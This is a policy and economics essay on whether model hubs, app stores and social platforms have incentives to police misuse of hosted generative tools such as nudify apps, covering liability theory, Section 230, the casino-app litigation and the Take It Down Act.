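# Hosting platforms' incentives to police misuse of the generative models they host

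## What hosting platforms do and how they earn money

Generative AI models produce images, sound, video or text on request, and many reach the public through companies that did not make them. A model hub, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, is a website where users upload and download models. Apple and Google list apps built on models in their app stores, and social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and X carry ads for those apps. All of these companies are hosts, meaning that they store, list, run or advertise generative tools made by others.

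Some people use the tools to make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, or to make a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice using a recording of it. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual imagery of a real person shown without their consent, whether a camera or a model produced it. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children. Policing is anything a host does to find, block or remove abusive tools and uses, before or after a complaint. It costs money, and whether a host gains or loses by doing it is an open question.

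### From a model to an image

Someone who wants a fake nude picture of a particular woman can start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best-known example for images is Stable Diffusion, which a university group in Munich and the companies Runway AI and Stability AI released in August 2022. On its own, it cannot draw a private person whose face was not in its training data, but it can with an adapter, a small add-on file that teaches an existing model one subject or style. The most common kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so training one takes far less computing power and far fewer pictures than training a model (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*). Twenty photographs of a person can be enough, according to *From Celebrities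 to Anyone* (2026).

Whoever trains the adapter may upload it to a hub. Someone else downloads it, or runs it on the hub's machines if the hub offers that, and generates a picture of the woman in a scene that never took place. People then share the picture on a social platform or messaging service. The model's developers, the hub and that service have all been involved in making or spreading it.

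The other route is easier for the user. A business builds a nudify app, which is an app or site that can turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image (studies define the term differently). The customer supplies one photograph and waits a few minutes. If the app is in Apple's or Google's store, that company has reviewed and listed it, and may have collected the payment. If the customer found the app through an advertisement on Instagram, Instagram's owner, Meta, has earned money too.

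Other companies are involved besides the hosts. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on over a hundred primary sources to map the technologies involved into 11 categories, including training datasets, models, app stores, advertising platforms, search engines and payment processors. Payment processors have a good deal of power over hosts because a host that cannot take card payments would struggle to earn money.

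The hosts on either route need not have written the software that made the picture. A developer trained the base model, an individual creator or an app maker adapted it, and the user chose the victim. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, divide the roles on model hubs in much the same way. They interviewed 19 people who independently build and share image models, and found them uncertain how responsibility should be divided between the developers whose models they start from and the people who use the models they share.

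Sometimes the host and the developer are the same business. Ding and colleagues recount how, in December 2025, users of X had the chatbot Grok generate thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. One corporate group supplied the model, ran it and published the results, so Grok is a borderline case for this report. Hugging Face may also come to combine the two roles somewhat more. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026, and Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, describes Nvidia as already the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub. The sale has not closed, but Nvidia is aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

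### What each kind of host controls

A host can police misuse only where it has some control, and the points of control vary a good deal between kinds of hosts.

| Point of control | Model hub | App store | Social platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading | Anyone with an account | Registered developers | Users and advertisers with an account |
| Review before publication | Little or none for most files | Every app | Advertisements, largely by software |
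| Ranking | Search, tags, lists of popular models | Search, charts, suggestions | The feed, and the audience for each advertisement |
| Running the model | Often | No, the app maker arranges it | Usually not |
| Payment | Subscriptions and computing | Purchases inside apps | Advertisers' bills |
| Advertising | Minor | Paid places in search results | Main source of income |

Running the model probably matters most for policing. When a user downloads an adapter and runs it at home, the hub learns nothing about what the user makes with it, and its only real decision is whether to store the file. When the hub runs the model itself, every request and image passes through its machines, and it could in principle refuse them one at a time. Hugging Face runs models in its hosted demos, called Spaces, which are web pages where visitors can use a model without downloading anything. Civitai offers image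 generation on its own site. GitHub, a software-sharing site that also holds models, only stores them.

Unlike hubs, app stores inspect every app before anyone can install it. However, they normally do not see the photographs that customers upload afterwards, because those go to the app maker's servers. An inspector who tries an app can learn what it is able to do, but not what most customers do with it. A social platform sees less of the tool than a hub or an app store does. It has the advertisement's text and pictures, the page or app it links to, and the advertiser's payment details.

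### Where the money comes from

Hugging Face lets people share and download public models for free and sells related services. Its *Hub documentation* lists subscriptions for individuals and organisations, extra private storage at a base price of $18 per terabyte a month, and pay-as-you-go computing, including faster hardware for hosted demos. Subscribers also get monthly credits to spend on computing. Hugging Face adds no markup when customers run models through the outside computing companies it connects to, according to its *Inference Providers documentation*.

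Hugging Face therefore earns nothing directly from an abusive adapter on a public page, even if people download it thousands of times. A popular abusive demo on free hardware costs Hugging Face money, unless the demo's owner or visitors pay for more computing. Fees alone would seem to give the company little reason to want this traffic.

But Nvidia is not buying Hugging Face for its fees. The $12.93 billion price is about 86 times revenue, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026), which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. Huang instead emphasizes the platform's scale, with more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 1 million applications. If a hub's value comes from being where everyone puts their models, anything that makes uploading slower or less certain threatens that value, even when the particular uploads bring in no money.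 A scandal also threatens it, and it is hard to tell from the accounts alone which threat is greater.

Civitai's income depends more closely on what its users make than Hugging Face's does, because it sells image generation as well as storage. Wagner and Cetinic found that daily image posts there rose from an average of 864 in January 2023 to about 179,000 at the end of 2024. Gorwa and Veale (2024) judged in *Moderating model marketplaces* that people seeking to create and consume pornography drove a substantial part of the site's traffic. Most pornography is not NCII, but Civitai also ran a "bounty" system in which users offered rewards for models of a chosen subject, including specific real people. With customers like these, Civitai has more to lose from strict rules than Hugging Face does.

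App stores take a commission on digital purchases that customers make through the store's payment system, so when a nudify app sells more credits, the store earns more from the abuse. Social platforms charge advertisers for views or clicks, and they earn money from a nudify app's ads just as they do from any other advertiser's.

The commissions and advertising fees that Apple, Google and Meta earn from abusive apps are too small to influence companies of their size. Ding and colleagues describe nudify apps as a multi-million dollar economy, while each of the three companies takes in well over a hundred billion dollars a year. The expense of policing seems a likelier reason for weak enforcement, since a store or platform that wants to catch a few hundred bad apps or advertisers has to examine all the others too, and will turn away some honest ones by mistake.

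### Hosting content and hosting a tool

Models are harder to judge than photographs, which a social platform can see in full when deciding whether to remove them. Gorwa and Veale give two reasons for this difficulty.

Generative models memorise part of their training data. The open language model GPT-J, for example, memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a user can easily retrieve a stored picture from a model, hosting the model is close to hosting the picture. Models can also reconstruct things that were never in the data in that form, such as a person's voice saying words the person never said. The host usually cannot see the training data, so it may not know what the model contains until users find it.

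Deleting a model that was used to make an abusive picture, rather than just the picture, may prevent thousands more. But models, like most tools, have many uses, so deleting one may also take a useful tool away from people who did nothing wrong. Gorwa and Veale set out three grounds on which a host could decide whether to remove a model. It could judge the intended use from the model's name, description and documentation. It could act once it learns that somebody has misused the model. Or it could estimate the likely use from what the model can do. They compare these grounds to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility regardless of fault). Intended use is by far the easiest to check. The other two require people who can monitor how a model is used or predict how it will be used.

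Three cases show how much depends on the choice.

An adapter that reproduces one celebrity's face need not contain anything sexual. A fan might want the actress on an invented film poster, and if the uploader describes the adapter that way, it passes a check of intended use. Checking for known misuse helps little, because the hub rarely learns what people do after downloading. A check of likely use would count against the adapter, at least on a site that also hosts models made for pornography, since a user can combine the two. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Of all tools, such an adapter comes closest to being content, because it exists to reproduce one person. A host could ask whether that person agreed instead of guessing how the adapter will be used. By August 2023, Hugging Face's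 rules already restricted content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents.

A general image editor changes a photograph according to a written instruction, such as to remove a car or make it evening. Its intended use is innocent, and judged by that use, deleting it would make no sense. Yet *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a study of hosted demos on Hugging Face by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that most of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The figures describe free public demos, including some that AI Forensics set up itself, so they may not hold for the same editor inside a paid design program. The sensible remedy is to filter requests and leave the model up. Only the party that runs the model can filter its requests, and AI Forensics found signs of any moderation in just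 3% of the demos it audited.

All three grounds lead to the same answer for an app sold for undressing people, and the host needs only to read the sales pitch. In 2019, GitHub removed copies of an undressing program but left a general face-swapping project online. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) reports that Apple and Google have begun to remove apps that market themselves this way. But developers can rewrite their sales pitches. If an app calls itself a photo editor and still undresses people, it becomes the harder case above without any change to its software. Intended use is therefore the easiest thing for a host to check, but also the easiest check for an abusive developer to pass.

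### The claim under examination

The harm to the woman in the fake picture is external, meaning that it falls on someone outside the transaction between the host and its customer. It does not appear in the host's accounts unless a court, regulator, advertiser or payment processor intervenes, whereas the host does pay for reviewers and filters and loses revenue when policing drives customers away. The claim is roughly that a host polices too little when it bears little of the harm and most of the cost of preventing it. Hosts can also leave governance to a site's own community, which Kang and colleagues note lowers a platform's operating costs and liability and lets it present itself as a supporter of free expression.

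A host's written ban on NCII is weak evidence that concern for its reputation gives it an incentive to police misuse, because writing a rule costs almost nothing and the expense lies in enforcement. All the large hosts have such a ban, including Apple, Google, Meta, Civitai and GitHub. Hugging Face forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent", but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quotes that rule beside a description of dozens of hosted models that plainly break it. Hosts with similar rules also enforce them differently. After Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

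Politicians have also started to press hosting platforms on enforcement. On 30 July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, to ask how the company had made sure that hosted demos and other third-party tools complied with its policies (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

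## Economic theory: when a host gains from policing misuse

A host that cares only about money polices misuse when doing so saves more than it costs. Policing reduces the host's expected penalties, meaning the size of a fine or damages award multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. It also protects the host's reputation with customers, advertisers and investors. On the other side are the expense of review and the revenue the host gives up when it turns users away. So the host acts when

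*pF* + *R* ≥ *C* + *V*

where *p* is the amount by which policing lowers the probability of a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, *R* is the reputational loss avoided, *C* is the cost of review and *V* is the revenue given up. External harm has no term of its own, and affects the host's decision only through *pF* and *R*.

For society, policing is worthwhile when *H* ≥ *C* + *L*, where *H* is the external harm avoided and *L* is what lawful users lose when the host blocks something they had a good use for. The condition omits the penalty because it only moves money from one party to another, and omits the host's lost revenue and reputation because they are mostly transfers too. It also gives no weight to what abusers lose, a moral choice that economists do not always make.

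In an invented example, a host could review its listings for $4 million a year and would lose $2 million in revenue by doing so. Without review, it faces a 5% chance of a $20 million penalty and $1 million of damage to its reputation. Review would remove both.

| | Host | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty avoided | +$1m | |
| Reputational loss avoided | +$1m | |
| External harm avoided | | +$50m |
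| Cost of review | −$4m | −$4m |
| Revenue given up | −$2m | |
| Loss to lawful users | | −$3m |
| Total | −$4m | +$43m |

In this example, policing misuse would cost the host $6 million and gain it $2 million, made up of a $1 million reputational gain and $1 million from avoiding a 5% chance of a $20 million penalty. The host therefore does nothing, and society forgoes $43 million. The host would start to act if the probability of the penalty reached 25%, because the expected penalty would then be $5 million and the reputational gain would cover the remaining $1 million of the cost. If the probability stayed at 5%, the penalty would have to rise to $100 million to have the same effect, and a small hub could not pay that.

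Displacement, the movement of misuse to another host after one host acts, reduces society's gain from policing but not the host's. If 60% of the misuse moves elsewhere, policing avoids only $20 million of harm, and the social gain falls from $43 million to $13 million. If 86% moves, the social gain disappears. The host's reputation recovers either way, because the pictures now come from another site. A host under enough pressure might therefore spend millions on policing that prevents little harm overall.

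Real hosts choose how much to police, not just whether to. The first few reviewers catch the most blatant listings and each later one catches less, so even a host with weak incentives will probably do a little policing, though the theory predicts it will do too little.

### Makers and users beyond the law's reach

It is not obvious that the law should target hosts at all. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff turned this into a test for strict liability, in which a court asks which party was best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison.

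The cheapest way to prevent the harm from a nudify app is for the maker not to build it or the customer not to use it, since neither requires hiring a reviewer. The victim can do little except keep every photograph of herself off the internet. If courts could make makers and customers pay for the harm, there would be little reason to involve anyone else.

Those liable for harm often cannot pay for all of it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this changes their behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because he can lose no more than he has. He therefore takes too little care, and he also takes up risky activities that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the damage. For an app that exists to undress people in images, the second effect matters more, because there is no careful way to run it.

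Some wrongdoers have money but can't be found. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate this problem from insolvency, whereas earlier writers tended to treat the two as one. An anonymous app maker abroad may be both hard to find and unable to pay. If Shavell's man with $30,000 also had only a one in ten chance of being caught, he would expect to pay $3,000 for $100,000 of harm.

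Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, direct regulation and criminal punishment. Most require the state to find the wrongdoer first. Another remedy is to extend liability to a party connected with the wrongdoer. This reduces risk to the degree that the party has assets at stake and can control what the wrongdoer does, and a host often has both the assets and the control.

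*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) applies this reasoning to computer viruses. It begins with the example of a delivery driver and the retailer who employs him. If victims can find the driver, he can pay, and he and the retailer can bargain easily, it does not matter which of them the law holds liable, because they will agree on whatever inspections and drug tests are worthwhile and use wages to settle who bears the risk. But if the driver has no money, the retailer does better by leaving the liability with him, since victims can collect only what he has. Terms of service that make an anonymous developer solely responsible for an app have much the same effect.

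Lichtman and Posner then look for two features in the party that might be held liable. One is control, the ability to detect or deter the wrong. The other is influence over how much of the activity takes place. Even a retailer that can do nothing more to make its drivers careful will raise its prices and make fewer deliveries if it has to pay for accidents. Lichtman and Posner do not think either feature is enough to justify liability. A telephone company could probably reduce crank calls by monitoring everyone's calling patterns, but the loss of privacy and the interference with ordinary calls would be worse than the crank calls.

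They thought internet providers did have enough control over viruses to justify some liability. Critics replied that the providers were already dealing with the problem.

Gatekeeper liability is legal responsibility placed on a third party because it can prevent someone else's wrongdoing. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, set out four conditions under which it is likely to work. First, the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer fail to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper lacks sufficient reasons of its own to stop the misconduct. Third, the gatekeeper can stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has in the market. Fourth, legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

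The requirement about alternatives is the hardest for a model hub to meet. An iPhone app that Apple rejects loses most of its potential customers, though its maker can still run a website. But when a hub deletes an adapter, anyone with a copy can upload it somewhere else. The case for liability therefore looks stronger for app stores than for hubs that only store files. It is also stronger for a hub's hosted demos than for its downloads, because someone has to supply the computing power to run a demo.

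### A host that charges makers for access

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) presents a formal model of a single host that deals with two types of firm. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction with a user than safe firms do, but are more likely to injure somebody. The host cannot tell them apart at first. It sets a price per interaction and decides how much effort to put into finding and blocking harmful firms, with each extra unit of effort costing more than the last.

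The figures in this example are invented. Each use of a safe app is worth $8 to its maker and has a 10% chance of causing $40 of harm, or $4 on average. Each use of an abusive app is worth $10 to its maker and has a 50% chance of causing the same harm, or $20 on average. One maker in ten offers an abusive app, and no maker can pay damages.

The host charges $8, the most that safe makers will pay, and abusive makers pay it too. Without liability, the host earns $8 whenever somebody uses an abusive app, so it spends nothing on finding such apps. Hua and Spier prove more generally that a host does no policing if it is not liable and makers are sufficiently judgment-proof.

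If the host must pay the full $40 whenever harm occurs, it loses $12 on each use of an abusive app ($20 in expected damages less the $8 fee), so it starts looking for such apps. In the model, it searches slightly too hard, because society loses only $10 on each use (the $20 of harm less the $10 that the use was worth to the maker). Damages of $36 would bring the host's loss to exactly $10, so Hua and Spier conclude that the best level of liability may be less than the harm that makers don't pay for.

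That conclusion depends on counting an abusive maker's gain as a benefit to society. Many people would give no weight to the profits of an app that undresses women without their consent. If those profits are excluded and the calculation is otherwise unchanged, the social loss is the full $20. Even full liability is then too weak, because the host still keeps its $8 fee, and damages would have to reach $56 for $40 of harm.

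A host can also deter abuse through the price it charges. If makers could pay only $10 of the $40, an abusive app would be worth $5 per use to its maker after expected damages, and a safe one $7. The host could charge $7, which would keep all the safe makers and drive out the abusive ones without any inspections. With one abusive maker in ten, it would also earn more than by charging everyone $5. So makers need not be able to pay for all the harm they do, as long as they can pay enough to make abusive apps less profitable than safe ones. Hua and Spier note that a non-refundable application fee or a bond would further help the host keep abusive makers out.

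An app store could do this fairly easily because it already knows who its developers are and charges them. A hub with free public uploads has no price to raise, so it would have to start charging the people whose uploads make it valuable.

In the main version of the model, there is one host, and victims sue at no cost and always know whom to sue. In practice, a woman who finds a fake picture of herself may not know which tool made it. When Hua and Spier add the cost of going to court, they find that hosts may need to bear more liability where harmful firms cannot be priced out, partly because fewer victims sue. When they add a competing host, the best level of liability can be lower than for a monopoly.

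### Effects on lawful makers

Liability also affects the people who make and use lawful tools. Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2021), in *Platform Liability and Innovation*, study a marketplace where innovators sell original products and imitators sell cheap copies, some of which infringe the innovators' rights. Buyers can tell originals from copies and like having the choice. The marketplace takes a percentage of every sale and decides how carefully to screen for infringing copies. It escapes liability if it screens to a required standard and removes what it finds.

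More screening raises an innovator's profit on each product, because fewer copies compete with it. But it makes the marketplace less attractive to buyers, and if enough of them leave, innovators earn less overall and develop fewer products. Liability can therefore increase or reduce innovation, depending on how readily buyers leave. If it reduces innovation, everyone in the economic model is worse off, including the imitators. The marketplace may also prefer not to screen even when screening costs nothing, because cheap copies attract customers. A hub whose traffic depends on permissive rules may be in the same position.

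The finding that liability can leave everyone worse off does not carry over to NCII. "Everyone" in this model means the marketplace, its sellers and its buyers, and the copies do not directly harm buyers. The person in a fake nude picture may be none of these, and any estimate of whether liability makes society worse off would have to include her loss.

Jeon and colleagues' comparison of strict liability with negligence is more useful. Under negligence, a host pays only if it fell short of a standard of care. This rule tends to do better when victims struggle to prove that an infringing product caused their loss, because strict liability has little effect if victims can rarely enforce it. Victims of NCII usually have the same difficulty, which is an argument for rules about what a host must do, since a regulator can check compliance without tracing each picture to a tool.

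### Liability that depends on knowledge

A safe harbour frees a host from liability for what users supply, sometimes on conditions. A common condition is that the host did not know about the material, or removed it after being notified (notice and takedown). This can penalise a host for looking for misuse, because finding it gives the host knowledge that can end its protection.

Suppose the host in the first example starts reviewing its listings. Its reviewers find many clearly abusive tools, which they remove, and many doubtful ones, which they leave up. If some of the doubtful tools turn out to be abusive, the host's files are now evidence that it knew about them. Say this raises the chance of the $20 million penalty from 5% to 15%. In the first example policing saved the host $1 million, but here it adds $2 million to expected penalties, so the host would do better to wait for complaints.

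Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, write that European safe harbours create "perverse incentives for platforms not to monitor online activity". A host can also organise its business so that it learns less about misuse. Lichtman and Posner give the example of taxi companies that make each cab a separate corporation, and urge courts to be sceptical of any party that has chosen to be unable to detect wrongdoing. A hub that stopped running models and only offered downloads would learn much less about misuse and might face less legal risk as a result, although the same models would remain available.

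Lawmakers can respond by protecting hosts that search in good faith, by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, or by holding a host responsible for what it *should* have known. The last option removes the incentive not to look, but it comes close to a general duty to monitor, and a host that is unsure how much monitoring is enough may remove anything doubtful.

### Over-removal

Over-removal is when a host takes down lawful material or tools to avoid liability. Strict liability encourages it when the host earns only a small part of what a lawful tool is worth. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a general image editor brings a hub $1,000 a year, is worth $50,000 to its lawful users, and carries a 2% chance of a $100,000 claim. The hub expects to earn $1,000 and pay $2,000, so it deletes the editor. The deletion prevents $2,000 of expected harm but deprives lawful users of $50,000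 of value. Under a negligence rule, the hub could keep the editor by filtering requests to the required standard, if it knew what that standard was.

Hamdani, in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002), objected that internet providers do not capture the full value of the conduct they are supposed to police, so they will exclude too much of it. Lichtman and Posner reply that almost no seller captures the full value of what it sells. They think the more important point is that other people benefit when somebody goes online, and that the remedy for this is a subsidy or tax break. Restaurants also bring customers to neighbouring shops, but nobody proposes suspending the health code for that reason. Viruses also drive people off the internet, and do so less selectively than a provider that charges risky customers more.

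This reply is fairly convincing for internet providers, whose customers pay every month. It is weaker for a hub that gives lawful tools away, because the hub earns almost none of the value those tools create. Subsidies for hosting image editors also seem unlikely.

Hua and Spier seem to reach the opposite result. In their model, a host that sometimes blocks safe firms by mistake loses those firms' fees and becomes more reluctant to police, so the best level of liability is the same or higher. The two results differ because Hua and Spier's host charges safe firms as much as they will pay, so every mistaken removal costs it money. This suggests that an app store would be slower than a free hub to remove lawful tools under the same liability rule.

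The danger is smallest for apps sold for undressing people, which have very few lawful users to lose.

### The case for leaving it to the market

If abuse damages a host's reputation enough, *R* is large and no penalty is needed, as happens in some markets. Hua and Spier extend their model to shops, where buyers can refuse a deal. If buyers consider all the harm a product might do and can see how carefully the host screens sellers, they pay less on a badly policed site. The host then loses money from dangerous products even without lawsuits, so liability is unnecessary or even harmful. If buyers cannot see the screening, liability helps even when they consider all the harm, because the host would otherwise be tempted to promise careful screening and then skimp on it.

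Nudify apps meet neither condition. The customer gets the picture he wanted and someone else is harmed, so he is willing to pay just as much. For very judgment-proof sellers, Hua and Spier conclude that courts should make the host bear some of the remaining liability if and only if a large part of the harm falls on bystanders, or buyers are short-sighted about harm to themselves. NCII seems a very clear case of harm to bystanders. Voice-clone fraud is somewhat different because a social platform's own users may lose money to advertisements they see there, and may then trust the platform less.

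Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2020), in *Rethinking liability rules for online hosting platforms*, find that hosts' voluntary monitoring may fall short because hosts don't bear all of the harm and some of the relevant information is hidden. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, go further and reject the general claim that market incentives suffice. They point out that hosts can profit from bad actors, and that automated monitoring has made prevention more feasible than when lawmakers first granted immunity.

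The best counterexample comes from the internet providers that Lichtman and Posner wanted to make liable. A working paper announced on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2012) argues that Lichtman and Posner overlooked informal institutions among providers, which already set rules against malicious software and punished those who broke them. But providers can refuse to carry a careless provider's traffic, and viruses hurt their own paying customers. Model hubs do not depend on one another in this way. They depend on payment processors, advertisers and investors, which are not the victims of misuse either but may act on a victim's behalf if the publicity is bad enough.

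How a host earns its money affects how it moderates its users. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, model a social platform whose users like to post but may dislike reading extreme content. Removing that content drives away the people who post it and attracts others. A platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate than one funded by subscriptions, but it does so less aggressively, because it wants the largest possible audience. A subscription platform can accept losing some users if the rest will pay more for a cleaner site. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), finds that a subscription platform always gains from better moderation technology, while an advertising platform may not.

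This suggests that better detection software alone may not do much to change social platforms' conduct. However, the pressure in the model comes from readers who dislike what they see. Few readers will leave over a nudify app, because its advertisement can pass as one for a photo editor and the pictures customers make with it may never appear on the platform.

### Predictions that data can test

If the decision rule is right, hosts should change their conduct when a penalty, a payment processor's threat or a press report changes what they stand to lose, and not simply when abuse increases. If a host tightened its policing without any such change, perhaps because its staff think hosting these tools is wrong, that would be evidence against the rule.

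Data can also help show whether lost revenue or the cost of review is the main obstacle to policing. Removing an abusive app that somebody has already reported takes very little review, so a host that leaves it up probably wants the money or does not expect a penalty. A host that removes reported apps quickly but never searches for others is more likely to be saving on review, although a host that wants to avoid knowing about misuse would behave the same way. Observers can distinguish these two explanations once searching becomes cheap, because a host worried only about expense would then begin to search.

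Where reputation is the main pressure, policing should be strictest for what journalists can check, such as public names and descriptions, and weakest for what users do once they have a tool. Under strict liability, lawful tools should disappear soonest from the hosts that earn the least from them. If makers really are judgment-proof, suing only them should barely reduce the supply of abusive apps, and apps that a host removes should return under new names.

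Displacement is the hardest prediction to test because it requires counting misuse at several hosts before and after one of them acts. In the first example, a researcher who looked only at the host that acted would conclude that all the misuse had stopped, when 60% of it had moved to other sites.

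## United States law: what a host risks

Apple, Google, Meta, Hugging Face and Civitai all have headquarters in the United States. The most important US law on hosting, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, blocks most lawsuits that would hold a website liable for what its users supply. A protected host faces little chance of a penalty whether or not it polices misuse, so *pF* in the decision rule is close to zero.

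### Section 230 and its exceptions

Before 1996, American courts had given online services a reason not to look at what they carried. In 1991, a federal court decided that CompuServe was not liable for a newsletter that it carried but did not review. Four years later, a New York court held Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, largely because Prodigy moderated its message boards. *In re Casino-Style Games Litigation*, a case summary by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes how this left companies to choose between removing everything harmful, removing nothing, and no longer hosting other people's material.

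The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, uses a three-part test to decide who is protected. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, as every hub, app store and social platform does. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information. That information must come from another "information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. Two parties can be responsible for the same item, so a host has no protection for material it helped create.

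A host keeps this protection even when it knows about harmful content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that AOL was immune even though the victim of a hoax had told the company about the posts. An American host can therefore usually search for and find abusive adapters, or ignore a victim's complaint, without becoming liable.

Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law, so the Justice Department could prosecute a host that knowingly distributed CSAM. Most courts do not let victims use this exception to sue for damages. A provider that learns of apparent CSAM must also report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and a court can fine the largest platforms up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. The duty begins with actual knowledge and the law does not require anyone to search, so a host has a legal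 reason to avoid learning about CSAM on its platform.

The other important exception is for intellectual property. If a woman took the original of an altered photograph herself, she normally owns the copyright, and a host that ignores her copyright notice risks losing a separate safe harbour. It is less clear that she could use copyright against an adapter trained on her photographs. Appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers state laws protecting a person's likeness or voice.

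### Who made the picture

Courts treat a host as having helped to create unlawful content if it made a "material contribution" to what makes the content unlawful. In the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the website required people looking for housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped to develop discriminatory listings, but that it was immune for what users wrote in an open comments box because it had only invited them to comment.

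A hub that stores an adapter is in much the same legal position as a site that hosts user comments. The uploader gathered the photographs, trained the adapter and wrote the description. The hub lists the file, ranks it in search and leaves it up, as a publisher would, so Section 230 would probably defeat a state-law claim by a woman whose face the adapter reproduces. Civitai's bounties for models of real people were a little riskier, since a plaintiff could argue that the site had solicited unlawful models. Civitai would reply that its users chose the subjects.

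A hub's liability is much harder to determine when it runs a demo. The hub's computers produce the picture, so nobody uploaded it. But one user wrote the demo, another supplied the photograph and the instruction, and the hub provided computing power, as it does for thousands of harmless demos. Hugging Face could reasonably compare itself to a company that rents out servers. Civitai would find that comparison harder to make because it offers its own image generation service.

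During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect material an AI system generates, because generating it goes beyond selecting or organising what others supplied. His remark was not a ruling, but it indicates how a court might treat a platform whose own model makes the image. Such a platform has the weakest claim to immunity of any host because, although the user supplies the photograph and the request, the platform's model adds the naked body that makes the picture unlawful.

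Such a company will also find it harder to claim that somebody else provided the images if it argues that the First Amendment protects them as its own speech.

An app store that lists a nudify app is roughly as safe from liability as a hub that stores an adapter. The store also sells search placement to the app's developer, but that looks like ordinary promotion of someone else's product. The store's commission is a more promising target for a plaintiff than its search placements.

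### The casino-app cases

Apple, Google and Meta are defending lawsuits over "social casino" apps, in which players buy virtual chips that they cannot cash out. The plaintiffs say the apps break state gambling laws and the three companies share the proceeds. The lawsuits don't involve nudify apps, but an app store sells credits for undressing people in photographs the same way it sells virtual chips.

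District Judge Edward Davila at first ruled that Section 230 barred claims about promoting the apps and helping developers increase their revenue, but not claims about processing payments, according to *In re Google Play Store*, a later order in the litigation. The companies appealed. MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps* reports that the Ninth Circuit declined to decide the question and told Davila to go through the more than 120 claims individually. The plaintiffs then rewrote their complaints around payments, and Davila refused to dismiss any of the claims under Section 230.

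The case is before the Ninth Circuit again. In its opening brief, Apple (2026) argues that a duty not to process payments amounts to a duty not to distribute particular content for money, and that the statute has no exception for payments. Google (2026) adds that its payment system is a neutral tool, available to both lawful and unlawful apps. The plaintiffs answer in the *Plaintiffs Appellees Response Brief* (2026) that the companies act as the casino's cashier. EPIC, which supports the plaintiffs, argues that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it would impose a duty, arising from the company's role as a publisher, to monitor and remove other people's content.

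The disagreement is about whether Apple could obey the law without removing anything. It could switch off purchases in a casino app and leave the app in the store, which helps the plaintiffs. But Apple would first have to find out which apps were illegal, and Section 230 was meant to free it from that monitoring. The plaintiffs' argument seems somewhat stronger for nudify apps that a city attorney has already named, because the store would not need to look for them.

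EPIC's list of filings, which runs to 17 July 2026, includes no decision in the second appeal. Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would leave a gap in hosts' liability, because a store takes no commission on an app that earns its money elsewhere, and a hub with free downloads processes no payments.

Plaintiffs have also sued over a store's own advertising. In a case about cryptocurrency scams, users alleged that Google falsely advertised its Play Store as safe. A California federal judge dismissed the claims under Section 230 in September 2026 but allowed the plaintiffs to try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Whether a claim concerns a host's own conduct or its users' material evidently depends a good deal on how a lawyer drafts the complaint.

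### The Take It Down Act

Congress has created one duty that applies directly to NCII. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, requires a "covered platform", broadly a public site or app that mainly provides a forum for users' content, to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for these requests. It also makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish NCII, including realistic computer-generated images.

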